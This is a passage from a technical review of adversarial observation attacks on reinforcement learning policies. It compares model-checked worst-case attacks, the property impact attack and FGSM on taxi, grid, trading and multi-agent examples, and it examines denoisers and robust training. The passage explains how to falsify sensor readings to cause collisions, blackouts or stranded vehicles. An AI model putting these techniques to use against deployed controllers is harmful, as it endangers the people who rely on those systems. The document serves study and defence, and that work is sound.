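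Value iteration deals with both problems. It starts with x₁, x₂ and x₃ at zero, repeatedly computes the right-hand sides, and records a new action for a state only when that action strictly raises the state's value. Standing still never raises a value, so the program never records it. For ε = 1, the value at position 2 rises from 0 to 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999, approaching 0.1.

The values approach the worst case from below, so stopping early makes the policy look safer than it is. If the program stops once no value changes by more than 0.01, it stops after three rounds and returns 0.09. A user who accepts a probability of at most 0.095 would wrongly approve the policy. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, iteration with a threshold of 0.001 stopped 0.0015 short of the correct value, and they stress that a small final change does not guarantee a small error. Linear programming can give exact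 values, but they found it impractical for the large models common in verification.

A third method, policy iteration, repeatedly improves an attack. It solves the Markov chain for the current attack, looks for states where provoking a different action would do more harm, switches to those actions, and solves the chain again. For the five positions with ε = 2, it can start with no attack. At position 3, the value of moving right is then about 0.90, compared with 0.11 for moving left. At position 2, it is 0.10, compared with 0.012. The method switches both actions, and the next chain gives the final value of 0.9. Measuring the property impact of a feature also involves solving a chain for one fixed attack, but without then improving the attack.

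Forejt and colleagues compared these methods on eight protocol verification problems with 166,016 to about 1.9 million states. Policy iteration examined between 1 and 52 strategies for each problem. Value iteration needed less than 17 seconds for the largest model but more than ten minutes for one of the smallest, so the number of states is a poor guide to how long the calculation takes.

### The cost of several features

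If the attacker may change only one feature, there are at most 2ε + 1 observations to try in each state, which is three for ε = 1. If the attacker may change all ten of the taxi's features at once, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ε = 1 and up to 5¹⁰, almost ten million, for ε = 2. Gross and colleagues vary only one feature in each calculation.

Repeating their calculation for each of the ten features would cover only attackers who control the same single sensor throughout the run. Like the property impacts, the results would leave out harm that requires several false readings at once. They would also leave out an attacker who falsifies the fuel in one state and the distance in the next. To cover that attacker, B(s) can contain every observation in which at most one feature differs from the truth. This takes only 21 queries per state for ten features and ε = 1, but it still leaves out simultaneous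 changes.

In a small model, the program may need far fewer network queries than these numbers imply, because the same observation always leads to the same action and the program can store and reuse each answer. The taxi's MDP has 8,576 states. If a false observation must itself be one of these states, as Gross and colleagues' definition of an attack requires, then 8,576 queries are enough for all features and every ε. The program still has to look up the permitted observations for each state, but a lookup takes much less computation than running the network.

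Storing answers does not help when the observations are pictures. The Atari policies of 2017 observed 28,224 brightness values at a time. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, a single observation would have 3²⁸²²⁴ permitted falsifications, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

The model also grows, because the attacked MDP keeps every action the attacker can provoke and the states these actions lead to. If the attacker can provoke every action in every state, the program has to build the environment's entire MDP, which Storm could not handle even for the 10-by-10 grid with two moving obstacles. Gross and colleagues therefore recommend the property impact attack for larger environments, where the exact method runs out of memory sooner.

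In that extreme case, Pmax depends only on the environment. The five-position example reaches this point at ε = 3. Any other policy that moves left on some observations and right on others would also have a Pmax of 81/82 if the attacker could show it every position.

### Attackers who keep count

Gross and colleagues define an attacker that always shows the same false observation in the same state. Pmax, however, is the maximum over all strategies, including those that depend on the whole run so far or choose at random.

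For plain reachability, an attacker gains nothing from memory, because a deterministic and memoryless strategy always attains the optimum. If Pmax(F empty) is 0.1, even an attacker with a perfect memory cannot raise the probability above 0.1, and a table of false observations achieves that value.

The same holds for φ U ψ when φ and ψ are conditions on single states, even though this property concerns the order of events. If φ fails before ψ has held, the run can no longer satisfy the property, so the model checker turns the states where this happens into dead ends and solves an ordinary reachability problem. The attacker doesn't have to remember whether φ held earlier, because the run would have ended if it hadn't.

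Deadlines are different. Imagine a car that reaches a junction after one step or, if a traffic light delays it, after two steps, each with probability 0.5. The attacker wants a collision within three steps. At the junction he has two options:

- He can make the policy turn left, which causes a collision on the next step with probability 0.5. Otherwise the car is safe for good.
- He can make it turn right, which always causes a collision, but only after two steps.

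If the car arrives after one step, turning right is better for the attacker, because the collision comes just in time. If it arrives after two steps, only turning left can still cause a collision before the deadline. An attacker who counts the steps therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. An attacker who always shows the same false observation at the junction succeeds with probability 0.5, whichever observation it is.

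*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) confirms that deadlines can make memory necessary. The algorithm that Forejt and colleagues give for such properties computes a value and stores the best action for each combination of state and number of remaining steps. For "a collision within 100 steps", the attacker's table may therefore need up to 100 entries per state.

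This affects two of the properties that Gross and colleagues tested, a collision and a power blackout, each within 100 steps. They write that an attacker can extract one falsification for each state, but one per state may not be enough for these properties. Pmax is correct for an attacker who counts steps, but for one who doesn't, it is an upper limit that may be unreachable, as with the 0.75 at the junction. A claim that the policy is robust remains valid in both cases, because Pmax never understates what the attacker can achieve.

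Some properties about the order of events require memory even without a deadline. Suppose the attacker wants the taxi to visit the gas station first and then run out of fuel before its first delivery. The taxi has three units of fuel left. If it has not yet been to the station, the attacker should show the true reading so that the policy goes there. If it has already refuelled, he should show four units to send it towards the passenger. The taxi's features do not record the visit, so the attacker has to remember it.

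According to the *Strategies* page of the manual for the model checker PRISM, the program generates finite-memory strategies for properties with a step limit and for those in linear temporal logic. The states in such a strategy belong to a product model, which combines the original states with the memory. An attacker who uses the strategy as a lookup table therefore has to track the memory during the run.

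He can also add this memory to the environment's model as a feature, just as he could to express such goals as rewards. He must hide the feature from the policy, because it might change the policy's actions, and COOL-MC has an option for this. In the enlarged model, a table with one false observation per state is enough again.

### What a result of zero proves

If Pmax(F empty) is zero for false fuel readings with ε = 1, no attack of this kind can make the taxi run out of fuel in the model. The model checker's proof covers only that model, feature and bound.

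For reachability, this proof is especially reliable because it requires no numerical iteration. The model checker's initial graph search is enough to show that no available actions can lead from the initial state to a bad one. The search considers only which transitions are possible, so the proof holds even if the transition probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can really occur.

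If the probability is 0.2 both without an attack and in the worst case, the impact is also zero, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing two computed numbers that both depend on the model's probabilities.

Unavailable actions can create a gap in the proof. The definition of Ω excludes them, while the tool that builds single chains replaces them with available ones by its alphabetical rule. If the real system also replaces unavailable actions, an attacker might cause an accident through an action missing from Ω. To cover this attack, the calculation must use the real system's replacement rule. COOL-MC's documentation recommends making all actions available in every state where possible, which is meant to improve training but also closes this gap.

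If the model omits a transition, the proof may not hold for the real system. Suppose someone models the five positions without the 10% chance of slipping. In that model, the agent goes from position 2 to 1 and then to the goal. With ε = 1, the attacker can change the agent's action only at position 3, which the agent never reaches, so Pmax is zero. If the real agent does have a 10% chance of slipping, the same attacker can get it into the pit with probability 0.1.

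In the model without slipping, raising the bound ε from 1 to 2 increases Pmax from 0 to 1, because the attacker can then show position 4 when the agent is at position 2. The agent moves right to position 3, observes 4 again, and moves into the pit.

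## How the three kinds of attack compared

Gross and colleagues tried three attacks on trained networks: the worst-case attack on one feature, the property impact attack on the same feature, and FGSM on the whole observation. They used nine cases from four environments, one of which was the taxi. The others were:

- **Collision avoidance:** an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles and observes the coordinates of both. The attacker wants a collision within 100 steps.
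- **Smart grid:** a controller adjusts how much renewable and non-renewable energy a network produces. If consumption exceeds production, there is a blackout, and the attacker wants one within 100 steps.
- **Stock market:** a trader buys, holds or sells shares, and the attacker wants the trader to go bankrupt.

The table gives the impact of each attack, which is the change it causes in the probability of the attacker's goal. The run time in seconds is in brackets.

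| Attacker's goal | Feature, ε | Worst case, one feature | Property impact attack | FGSM, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trapped with a passenger | "done" flag, 1 | 0.44 (9) | 0.19 (20) | 0.00 (6) |
| Taxi dry with a passenger | fuel, 2 | 1.00 (25) | 0.25 (20) | 0.00 (6) |
| Bankruptcy | selling price, 1 | 0.81 (15) | 0.08 (20) | 0.00 (4) |
| Collision | x of obstacle 1, 1 | 0.86 (65) | 0.46 (213) | 0.87 (211) |
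| Blackout | non-renewable output, 1 | 0.95 (2) | 0.39 (2) | 0.98 (2) |
| Taxi trapped without a passenger | "done" flag, 1 | 0.00 (9) | 0.00 (20) | 0.00 (6) |
| Taxi dry without a passenger | y, 2 | 1.00 (27) | 1.00 (20) | 1.00 (6) |
| Taxi dry after refuelling | x, 1 | 1.00 (24) | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (6) |
| Taxi dry before the first job, restricted route | x, 1 | 1.00 (30) | 1.00 (6) | 1.00 (6) |

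The property impact attack did more damage than FGSM in three cases, less in two, and the same in four. It matched the worst case for its feature in four cases, but in one of these the worst case is zero because no false reading of the "done" flag can trap the taxi without a passenger.

Gross and colleagues conclude that the two attacks have similar impacts, and the averages over the nine cases are close, at 0.49 for the property impact attack and 0.54 for FGSM. But in five of the cases the impacts differ, by between 0.08 and 0.59. FGSM's impact was always either zero or at least 0.87.

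### Starting probabilities and repeated labels

Both versions of the paper give the probability without attack as 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout, but these values are inconsistent with the other numbers. The worst-case attack raises the probability of a collision to 0.87 and has an impact of 0.86, so the starting probability must be about 0.01. The same subtraction gives about 0.02 for a blackout. If a blackout had a starting probability of 0.2, no attack could change that by more than 0.8, yet FGSM has an impact of 0.98. Both published values are probably missing a zero. With the corrected values, FGSM makes a blackout practically certain.

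The paper also uses one label for both formulas about running out of fuel, with and without a passenger, and another for both formulas about the gas station. Its results table lists only the labels, so the reader has to work out which formula belongs to which row.

The FGSM results help distinguish the passenger formulas. FGSM changes every feature, whichever one a row names, so with ε = 2 both rows involve the same attack on the same taxi. Its impact is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so the rows must describe different events. The order of the formulas in the paper suggests that the fuel row is the one with a passenger. The paper explains the results by saying that this goal requires the taxi to keep making some correct decisions, which also fits that reading.

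The two gas station rows have even more in common, since they use the same feature, bound and policy. Each attack with a fixed falsification therefore produces the same Markov chain for both rows, which differ only in the formula evaluated on it. As explained earlier, neither formula, as printed, requires a visit to the station. The rows therefore amount to roughly one finding, that these attacks always strand the taxi before its first delivery.

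### Why FGSM fails when the agent must stay competent

Four of the six taxi rows use ε = 1, and for FGSM all four describe the same attack, under which the taxi always runs out of fuel before finishing its first job. Both traps require the taxi to finish one job and never run out of fuel, so the probability of either is zero under this attack.

With ε = 2, FGSM again leaves the taxi out of fuel in every run, always with no passenger on board. To run out of fuel with a passenger, the taxi must first drive to the passenger and choose "pick up" in the right cell. The policy apparently fails to do this when FGSM changes all ten features it observes.

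This follows from FGSM's purpose, which *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, describes as undermining the policy's performance. FGSM works well when poor performance leads to the outcome the attacker wants. For example, a badly controlled power grid has blackouts, and an agent that moves wrongly among obstacles hits one. FGSM is the wrong approach for a goal that requires ten good decisions and one bad one, because it pushes against every decision.

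The property impact attack on the "done" flag leaves the taxi's position, fuel and passenger readings accurate. The policy can still complete a job, collect the next passenger and refuel, and in 19% of runs it then never delivers that passenger. It stays competent because the attack changes only one feature. The model checker shows which feature to choose. The choice matters because falsifying the x coordinate instead strands the taxi before its first job, so that attack could never cause this failure.

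The paper does not explain why FGSM never bankrupts the trader. The trader may stop buying when it misreads all five features, and it cannot lose money on shares it does not own.

This explanation fits all five cases in which the attacks differ, but it was formed after the results were known. A proper test would sort new goals in advance by whether they need a partly competent agent, then check whether the property impact attack performs best only on those that do.

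### How FGSM can exceed the "optimum"

For collisions and blackouts, FGSM did slightly more damage than the attack that the paper calls optimal. This is possible because that attack is optimal only among attacks on a single feature. In the collision case, it can falsify one coordinate of one obstacle, while FGSM can change all seven features by one unit each.

Gross and colleagues gave all attacks the same ε "for a fair comparison", but ε limits only how far each feature may move, not how many may move. The worst case and the property impact attack can be compared fairly because both attackers control the same single sensor. The comparison with FGSM is less fair because the FGSM attacker controls all the sensors.

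FGSM's three losses are more informative than its two wins. An attacker who may change every feature may also change just one, so the worst case over all features is at least as bad as the worst case over one. FGSM was allowed to make changes that would have trapped the taxi with a passenger in 44% of runs, stranded it with a passenger in every run, and bankrupted the trader in 81% of runs, but its impact was zero in all three cases. Gross and colleagues did not compute the worst case over all features, so how far FGSM fell short of it in the collision case is unknown.

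The calculation might have been possible, at least in some environments. In the tool's documentation, Gross lists chains of 130 states for a stock market policy and 1,152 for a smart grid policy. With five features and ε = 1, each state has 3⁵ = 243 permitted observations, or about 280,000 in total for the smart grid. The chain would grow under attack, but the calculation would probably still be feasible.

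### How the gradient misses the worst reading

The property impact attack and the worst-case attack differ only in how they choose the false reading, yet the property impact attack had an impact of 0.39 for the blackout and 0.08 for the bankruptcy, compared with 0.95 and 0.81 for the worst-case attack. The gradient can fail to find the most damaging reading in several ways.

It can point to the wrong neighbouring value. Suppose the taxi has three units of fuel, ε is 1, and the network assigns these (invented) probabilities to the action "station":

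| Fuel reading | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "station" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that the curve through these points peaks slightly below 3, so the probability is already falling at 3. FGSM follows the slope and raises the reading to 4, and the taxi still heads for the station. A reading of 2 would have sent it to the passenger, which a program that tries all three readings finds at once. The slope describes readings very close to 3, such as 3.01, but the gauge shows only whole units. Training gives the network no particular reason to behave sensibly between whole numbers, so the slope can be a poor guide to what happens a full unit away.

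With ε = 2, as in the fuel case, FGSM skips readings that are off by only one, and it does not aim at the most harmful action. Both limits, described earlier, matter here as well.

Finally, the property impact attack has no rule for leaving the observation in a state unchanged. An attacker who wants to trap the taxi may need it to refuel correctly, and the best observation to show it at that point may be the true one. The worst-case attacker can do this because the true observation is among those it is permitted to show.

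The published results do not show how much of the FGSM attack's lower impact comes from attacking too often and how much from producing the wrong readings. One could find out by slightly changing the exact method so that the attacker chooses in each state only between the true observation and the FGSM observation, and then computing Pmax. If the impact on the trapped taxi rose from 0.19 to nearly 0.44, the main problem would be attacking too often. If it stayed near 0.19, the main problem would be the wrong readings.

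### The exact method was not always slower

The worst-case attack took less time than the property impact attack in four cases, the same time in one and more in four. In the collision case it took 65 seconds, while each of the two attacks that use FGSM took more than 200.

Gross and colleagues do not discuss this. One likely reason is that FGSM needs a backward pass through the network for every state, whereas the exact method with ε = 1 only runs the network forward on three observations. The number of states also matters. A taxi that soon runs out of fuel visits few states, which may be why FGSM took only six seconds in every taxi case.

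The times for the property impact attack probably exclude the search for the best feature. The attack on the x coordinate took six seconds, as long as a single FGSM attack, but a search would have had to build a chain for each of the ten features. The paper also doesn't explain how the features in the table were chosen. If another feature had a larger property impact for some goal, a full property impact attack would have done better than the table suggests.

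The nine cases don't test the authors' advice to use the property impact attack in larger environments, because the exact method finished in all of them. When the exact method finishes, an attacker has little reason to use the property impact attack, which is a heuristic. The attacker already knows the model and the policy, and *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is enough to compute a reward-minimising attack in time polynomial in the size of the model.

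### "Optimal" and "not necessarily optimal"

The paper's abstract describes using property impact "to craft optimal adversarial attacks", but the caption of the results table in the longer version calls these attacks "not necessarily optimal". The results support the caption. In five of the nine cases, the property impact attack fell short of the worst case for the feature it falsified, by between 0.25 and 0.75.

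The abstract's use of "optimal" is defensible only in a narrow sense. The attack it describes produces the largest absolute change in probability of any attack that uses FGSM to falsify a single fixed feature in every state. The attack taken from the permissive policy is optimal, but only for its feature and bound.

### One network per environment

Each environment had a single policy, a four-layer DQN, and the longer version by Gross and colleagues gives one random seed, 128, for all training runs. The group seems to have reused an existing taxi policy, because its earlier COOL-MC paper lists one with the same 60,000 training episodes and the same best average reward, −1,220.49.

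The probabilities have no sampling error, so the impact of 0.19 holds for this network in this model, but it is weak evidence about another taxi network trained in the same way. An attacker exploits the policy's responses to observations that rarely occur in normal operation, and training with a different seed could change those responses.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of robots that find their way around each other, suggests how large such differences can be. It trained a hardened policy with three seeds. The average success rate under attack was between 94.6% and 95.1% for all three, but the success rates in the hardest attack setting were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. If worst cases vary this much in general, a comparison of attacks needs several policies per environment.

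A further doubt is that the smart grid may be easy to black out. The policy's best average reward over 100 training episodes was −1,000.1, and the penalty for a blackout is 1,000, so most of those episodes probably ended in one. The finished policy has only a 2% risk of a blackout within 100 steps, so random exploratory actions, at least a tenth of the total, may have caused many of the blackouts in training. If a few random errors are enough to black out the grid, FGSM's near-certain success there is unimpressive. A baseline that falsifies readings at random would have shown how much the gradient added.

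All four models are also small and use whole numbers, which favours trying every reading. With one integer feature and ε = 1, there are three readings to try, and no gradient method can do better than trying all three. The results do not carry over to observations such as camera images or joint angles.

### What a fair comparison would need

The experiment's most obvious omission is the worst case over all features, which is the proper comparison for FGSM. The experiment also lacks a stronger gradient attack on the whole observation, such as PGD (projected gradient descent), which replaces FGSM's single step with several smaller ones. On integer features, PGD would have to use fractional values during these steps and round at the end. It should also start from several random points, because a single start can miss the worst falsification. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation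 Attacks* uses five starts as a check and keeps the lowest success rate.

The comparison also omits a learned attacker like the one Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021, although a simple reward can express a goal such as running out of fuel with a passenger on board. Since the exact worst case is known in all nine cases, testing a learned attacker would also show how close it comes to that worst case.

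Earlier work gave reason to expect a planning attacker to do much better than FGSM. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) divided the attack on a deterministic policy between two components, a director and an actor. The director is a network that learns by trial and error which action to provoke in each state, and the actor takes one FGSM step towards an observation that provokes it. If the step fails, the victim takes a different action, and the director learns from the result.

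With the same small bounds, the older gradient attack, which only makes the preferred action less likely, reduced a DQN policy's score in Pong from 21 to −10, and the director's attack reduced it to −21, the lowest possible score. In Road Runner, the older attack reduced the score from 46,278 to 17,012, and the director's attack reduced it to 0. Planning added little in Freeway, where the score was 12 under the older attack and 9 under the director's. The director's attack finds its false screens with a single gradient step, so its advantage probably comes from choosing better targets. Sun and colleagues measured only lost reward, but a director choosing among six taxi actions could pursue a property in the same way.

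The closest later comparison, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), also measures reward. It tested FGSM, PGD with ten steps, and a sparse attack that by default changes the two most influential features at each iteration. One task was to land a simulated spacecraft with a policy that observes eight features. The score is the reward averaged over bounds from 0 to 0.05, divided by the reward without attack, so a lower score means more damage. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a training algorithm for continuous actions such as engine thrust.

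| Policy | FGSM | PGD | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

For the DQN policy, FGSM did the most damage and the sparse attack the least, much as in the collision and blackout cases. Mohan and colleagues call the sparse attack the weakest on this task and attribute this to the small number of features it changes. But the order was different for their SAC policy on the same task, where PGD did the most damage and FGSM the least. In a highway driving task, none of the three attacks reduced the reward by more than about 3%.

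The comparison used 600 simulated episodes for each combination, but only one trained policy per algorithm and task, the same weakness as in the 2022 experiment. The ranking is based on reward, so it does not show which attack would be most likely to cause a particular accident.

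## 2023 onwards: checking defences under attack

A defender who has found a harmful attack can retrain the policy under that attack. In their 2022 paper, Gross and colleagues tried this on the taxi that a false "done" flag could trap with its passenger on board. They trained the policy for another 5,000 episodes while the property impact attack falsified the flag, then measured the impact of every feature again. The flag's impact had fallen from 0.19 to 0, but every other feature's impact was now 1, the highest possible value.

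During the extra episodes the flag was the only unreliable reading, so the policy may have learned to ignore it and rely more on the others. If so, the repair stopped attackers who can change only the flag but helped those who can change other readings.

The figures also fit a different explanation, because property impact is an absolute difference. If the retraining left the taxi trapped in every run, whether or not the flag was falsified, falsifying the flag would have an impact of 0. Falsifying any other feature might strand the taxi without fuel before it could become trapped, which would give an impact of 1. The probability of the trap without an attack would show which explanation is right, but Gross and colleagues report only the impacts.

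Even the zero for the flag applies only to FGSM's false readings, which fell well short of the worst case before the retraining. The paper gives no worst case for the retrained policy.

Whichever explanation is right, a defender has to check every feature again after each repair. For the taxi, this means checking eleven chains, which takes less than four minutes at the paper's figure of 20 seconds per attack.

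Some training methods repeat the repair with a new attacker each time. As *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes, they alternate between training an attacker against the current policy and updating the policy on runs under that attacker. This covers more attacks than a single repair, but the policy is still trained only against the attackers that the process happens to produce.

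### Denoisers and teams of agents

A denoiser is a second network that tries to repair the observation and leaves the policy unchanged. It receives the possibly false observation and estimates the true one, and the policy acts on that estimate. The estimate can be slightly wrong, as long as the policy still chooses the action it would have chosen from the true observation. However, a denoiser can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking.

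Researchers had judged denoisers for teams of agents by the loss of reward. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, computed the probabilities of particular failures instead. In their systems, several agents share one reward. Agent i observes a part Oᵢ(s) of the state, and its own network πᵢ picks its action. The joint policy lists the actions of all n agents:

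π(s) = (π₁(O₁(s)), π₂(O₂(s)), …, πₙ(Oₙ(s)))

The team then counts as a single agent whose action is a list of its members' actions, and COOL-MC can build the team's induced chain as before, by querying every agent's network in each state. This works only if every agent acts on its current observation alone.

The largest example is a factory with four machines and two jobs. Each job needs time on every machine, and a separate agent runs each machine. A machine breaks down for a step with probability 0.1, which delays its operation. The run ends early if two machines work on the same job at once, if a machine starts an operation in the wrong order, or if energy costs exhaust the budget.

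The factory's full MDP has 10,331,493 states and more than two billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The trained team reaches only about 11,600 states, roughly one in 900, but the calculation for this small chain still took over two hours, or about 0.7 seconds per state. This is probably because the tool has to go through every joint action in a state to find the one the networks chose, and four machines with three actions each have 3⁴ = 81 joint actions.

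The number of agents is therefore a separate limit. In a scalable example where each agent has two actions, the method handled up to 18 agents, which have 262,144 joint actions. With 19, the model became too large to parse. Checking the full MDP failed at 11 agents.

### With and without the denoiser

A denoiser adds one more function to the line of the program that selects the action:

```
    a = policy(denoise(delta(s)))
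```

The tool applies this to each agent separately. Without "delta", the line describes a defended team that nobody attacks, and without "denoise" it describes an attacked team with no defence. Gross and colleagues compared all four combinations, using FGSM with ε = 0.1 in every state. They prepared the denoisers as follows:

1. They recorded true observations while the policies were training: 1,000 for the factory, 11 for a railway with three trains, and 7 for a group of dining philosophers.
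2. They falsified each observation with the same FGSM attack.
3. They trained the denoiser to return the true observation for both the false version and the true one. To enlarge the data, they added thousands of artificial examples, which they made by shuffling the numbers within the falsified observations.

The table gives the probability of each failure.

| Failure | No attack, no denoiser | Attack only | Denoiser only | Attack and denoiser |
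|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Factory: two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Factory: bankruptcy | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers: run ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack made bankruptcy 25 times as likely, but it raised the probability of unfinished jobs only from 0.42 to 0.44. Someone who counted only finished jobs would hardly have noticed the attack. The denoiser restored every probability in the table to its original value in both the factory and the railway.

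In the dining philosophers environment, the denoiser caused the failure it was meant to prevent. Three agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, and the run ends if two agents reach for the same fork or if one of them starves. When nobody is attacking, the trained agents share the forks forever, but adding the denoiser makes every run end in one of these failures.

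A small error may be enough to cause this. The team's normal chain has seven states and seven transitions, so each state has exactly one successor and the agents repeat a fixed routine. A single wrong action in it can end every run. Gross and colleagues write that the denoisers do no harm in most cases, but they do not discuss this exception. Testing the team only under attack would not have revealed the cause, because the attacked team fails with or without the denoiser.

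Rounding each reading to the nearest whole number would have been a far simpler defence. The paper defines every feature as a whole number, and the attack changes each one by at most 0.1, so rounding would restore the true observation exactly. It would also leave true readings unchanged, so the philosophers' behaviour would not have had to change. Rounding doesn't help once ε reaches 1, because the attack can then change a fuel level of three to four, which is equally plausible.

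The denoisers' successes are also weak evidence that they would stop other attacks. FGSM was the only attack in the study, and the denoisers had trained on it with the same bound. It used only the policy's gradients, whereas an attacker who knows about the denoiser would use the gradients of both networks. The bankruptcy probability of 0.004 is exact only for the attack that Gross and colleagues checked.

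For an integer bound, a model checker could provide such a guarantee by treating the denoiser and the policy as one policy and querying it on every permitted observation. This method would not work with ε = 0.1 and fractional changes, because there are infinitely many permitted observations.

Later work on filtering observations has similar gaps. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a policy that drives on a simulated highway. One adds random noise, one is a network trained to reproduce clean observations, and one keeps only the main directions in which clean observations vary. The policy acts on the average of their outputs. FGSM raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone lowered it to about 0.25, and the combination lowered it to 0.09. The paper tests only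 FGSM and does not report results for the combined filter without an attack, the condition that revealed the problem with the philosophers' denoiser.

Filters can do a lot of harm in that condition or close to it. In Mohan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, RoAd-RL, a SAC policy for highway driving kept its full reward under all three attacks. Averaging the last three observations cut its reward to about 54%, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted cut it to about 16%. On the spacecraft landing task, however, the same averaging raised the SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, so a filter's results in one environment are evidently a poor guide to its effect in another.

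### Why defending is harder than attacking

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues object that nearly all defences target a specific, known attack. A new attack can then defeat each new defence. An attacker might even lie about his method to lure the defender into choosing a bad policy. They ask instead for a policy that holds up against the strongest permitted attack. The defender commits to a policy π, the attacker studies it and responds with δ, and the best defence attains

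max over π of min over δ of V(π, δ)

where V is the total reward that the defender collects on average. The inner minimum is the attacker's MDP, which he can solve in polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues prove that the outer problem is NP-hard once observation attacks are allowed, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-hard if a nearly optimal policy is good enough, and also if both sides must do without memory.

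Their proof reduces solving partially observable MDPs to finding a defence. For any partially observable MDP in which the agent observes o(s) in state s, the proof uses an attacker who can show only o(s) in each state s. This attacker has no choices to make, so the best defence against him is the best policy for the partially observable MDP. A fast method for finding defences would therefore solve all such MDPs quickly, but finding even nearly optimal memoryless policies for them is known to be NP-hard.

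The attacker has an easier task because he sees the true state and can choose the best falsification for each state separately.

The defender has to choose one action for each observation, whichever state produced it. With ε = 1, a taxi whose gauge shows three units may have two, three or four in its tank. Driving to the station may be essential with two units but a waste of time with four. The best compromise depends on how often each case occurs, which depends on the policy's actions at all other readings and on the attacker's response to them. Memory can help, because earlier observations may indicate which case is more likely, but it also gives the defender many more policies to choose from.

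The proof relies on an attacker who must show a prescribed observation, but an attacker limited by a bound ε can always show the true one. The proof alone therefore does not establish that the problem is equally hard for attackers limited in this way.

Without observation attacks, and if the defender sees the true state, the problem becomes tractable. Suppose the attacker can only replace the defender's action a with an action from a permitted set B(s, a), and each run has a fixed number of steps. Let Vₕ(s) be the most reward that the defender can secure from step h onwards. Against an attacker who wants to minimise this reward,

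Vₕ(s) = max over a of min over a′ in B(s, a) of Σₛ′ Tr(s, a′, s′) · [R(s, a′, s′) + Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

The calculation works backwards from the last step and takes polynomial time. Because the defender knows the state, a decision in one state no longer has to suit another. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to attacks on the state itself, to attacks on rewards that take finitely many values, and to attackers with their own goals. For runs of unlimited length, they prove a polynomial-time result for attackers whose only goal is to minimise the defender's reward.

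Sometimes a defender can avoid the attacker. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with pools of lava, and the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The best ordinary policy led through one of these regions, where false observations sent the agent into the lava and reduced its total reward from 3 to −100. The defensive policy took an equally short route between the regions and kept the full reward of 3. The agent received no false observations on this route, but the defence depended on knowing where the attacker could interfere.

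Checking a defence is much easier than finding the best one, because it only requires solving the attacker's MDP. If the model is small enough, a defender can train a policy by any method that seems to work and then compute the policy's worst-case performance under attack.

### A defence against 2,328 attackers

Walking robots have no finite model of this kind, so the evidence for their defences comes from attacks that failed. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) collected an unusually large amount of this evidence in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

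Their defence builds on the training penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for policies whose action probabilities change under false observations. Training multiplies this penalty by a weight λ, which developers usually choose by trial and error and then keep fixed. Andam and colleagues adjust it during training. The user sets a tolerance η, the share of the reward that an attack may cost. After each batch of runs, the program updates the weight:

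λ ← max(0, λ + ν · (C − η·|J|))

Here J is the current reward without attack, C is an estimated upper limit on the loss under attack, and ν is a small step size. The weight grows while C exceeds the tolerated loss and shrinks once C falls below it.

For C, the RaC-SA version uses a modified form of the 2020 damage limit. Andam and colleagues found an error in that limit and replaced the factor 2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) with 2/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this raises the factor from 19,802 to 20,000, so the limit is about as loose as before. They also average the change in action probabilities over the states that the policy visits, instead of taking the largest change. Another version, RaC-Radial, also accounts for how much worse the provoked actions are.

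The finished policy may exceed the tolerance, as the paper acknowledges, because the training method estimates the largest possible reward from recorded runs and leaves out a term for the change between successive policies. Both simplifications are meant to keep training stable.

For each training method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings. These were 432 RS attackers, 600 learned attackers of the 2021 type, and 1,296 that used the director and actor of Sun and colleagues. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 hours of processor time. The table shows the reward without attack and under the most damaging of the three kinds of attack.

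| Robot | ε | Fixed weight: none / worst | RaC-SA: none / worst | RaC-Radial: none / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

The adjustable weight made the biggest difference on Walker2d, where the policy with a fixed weight lost almost all its reward. On Hopper, RaC-Radial did best under attack but still lost 43% of its reward, although the tolerance was 20%. This comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted reward and the table reports undiscounted reward. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned the most without attack and the least under attack.

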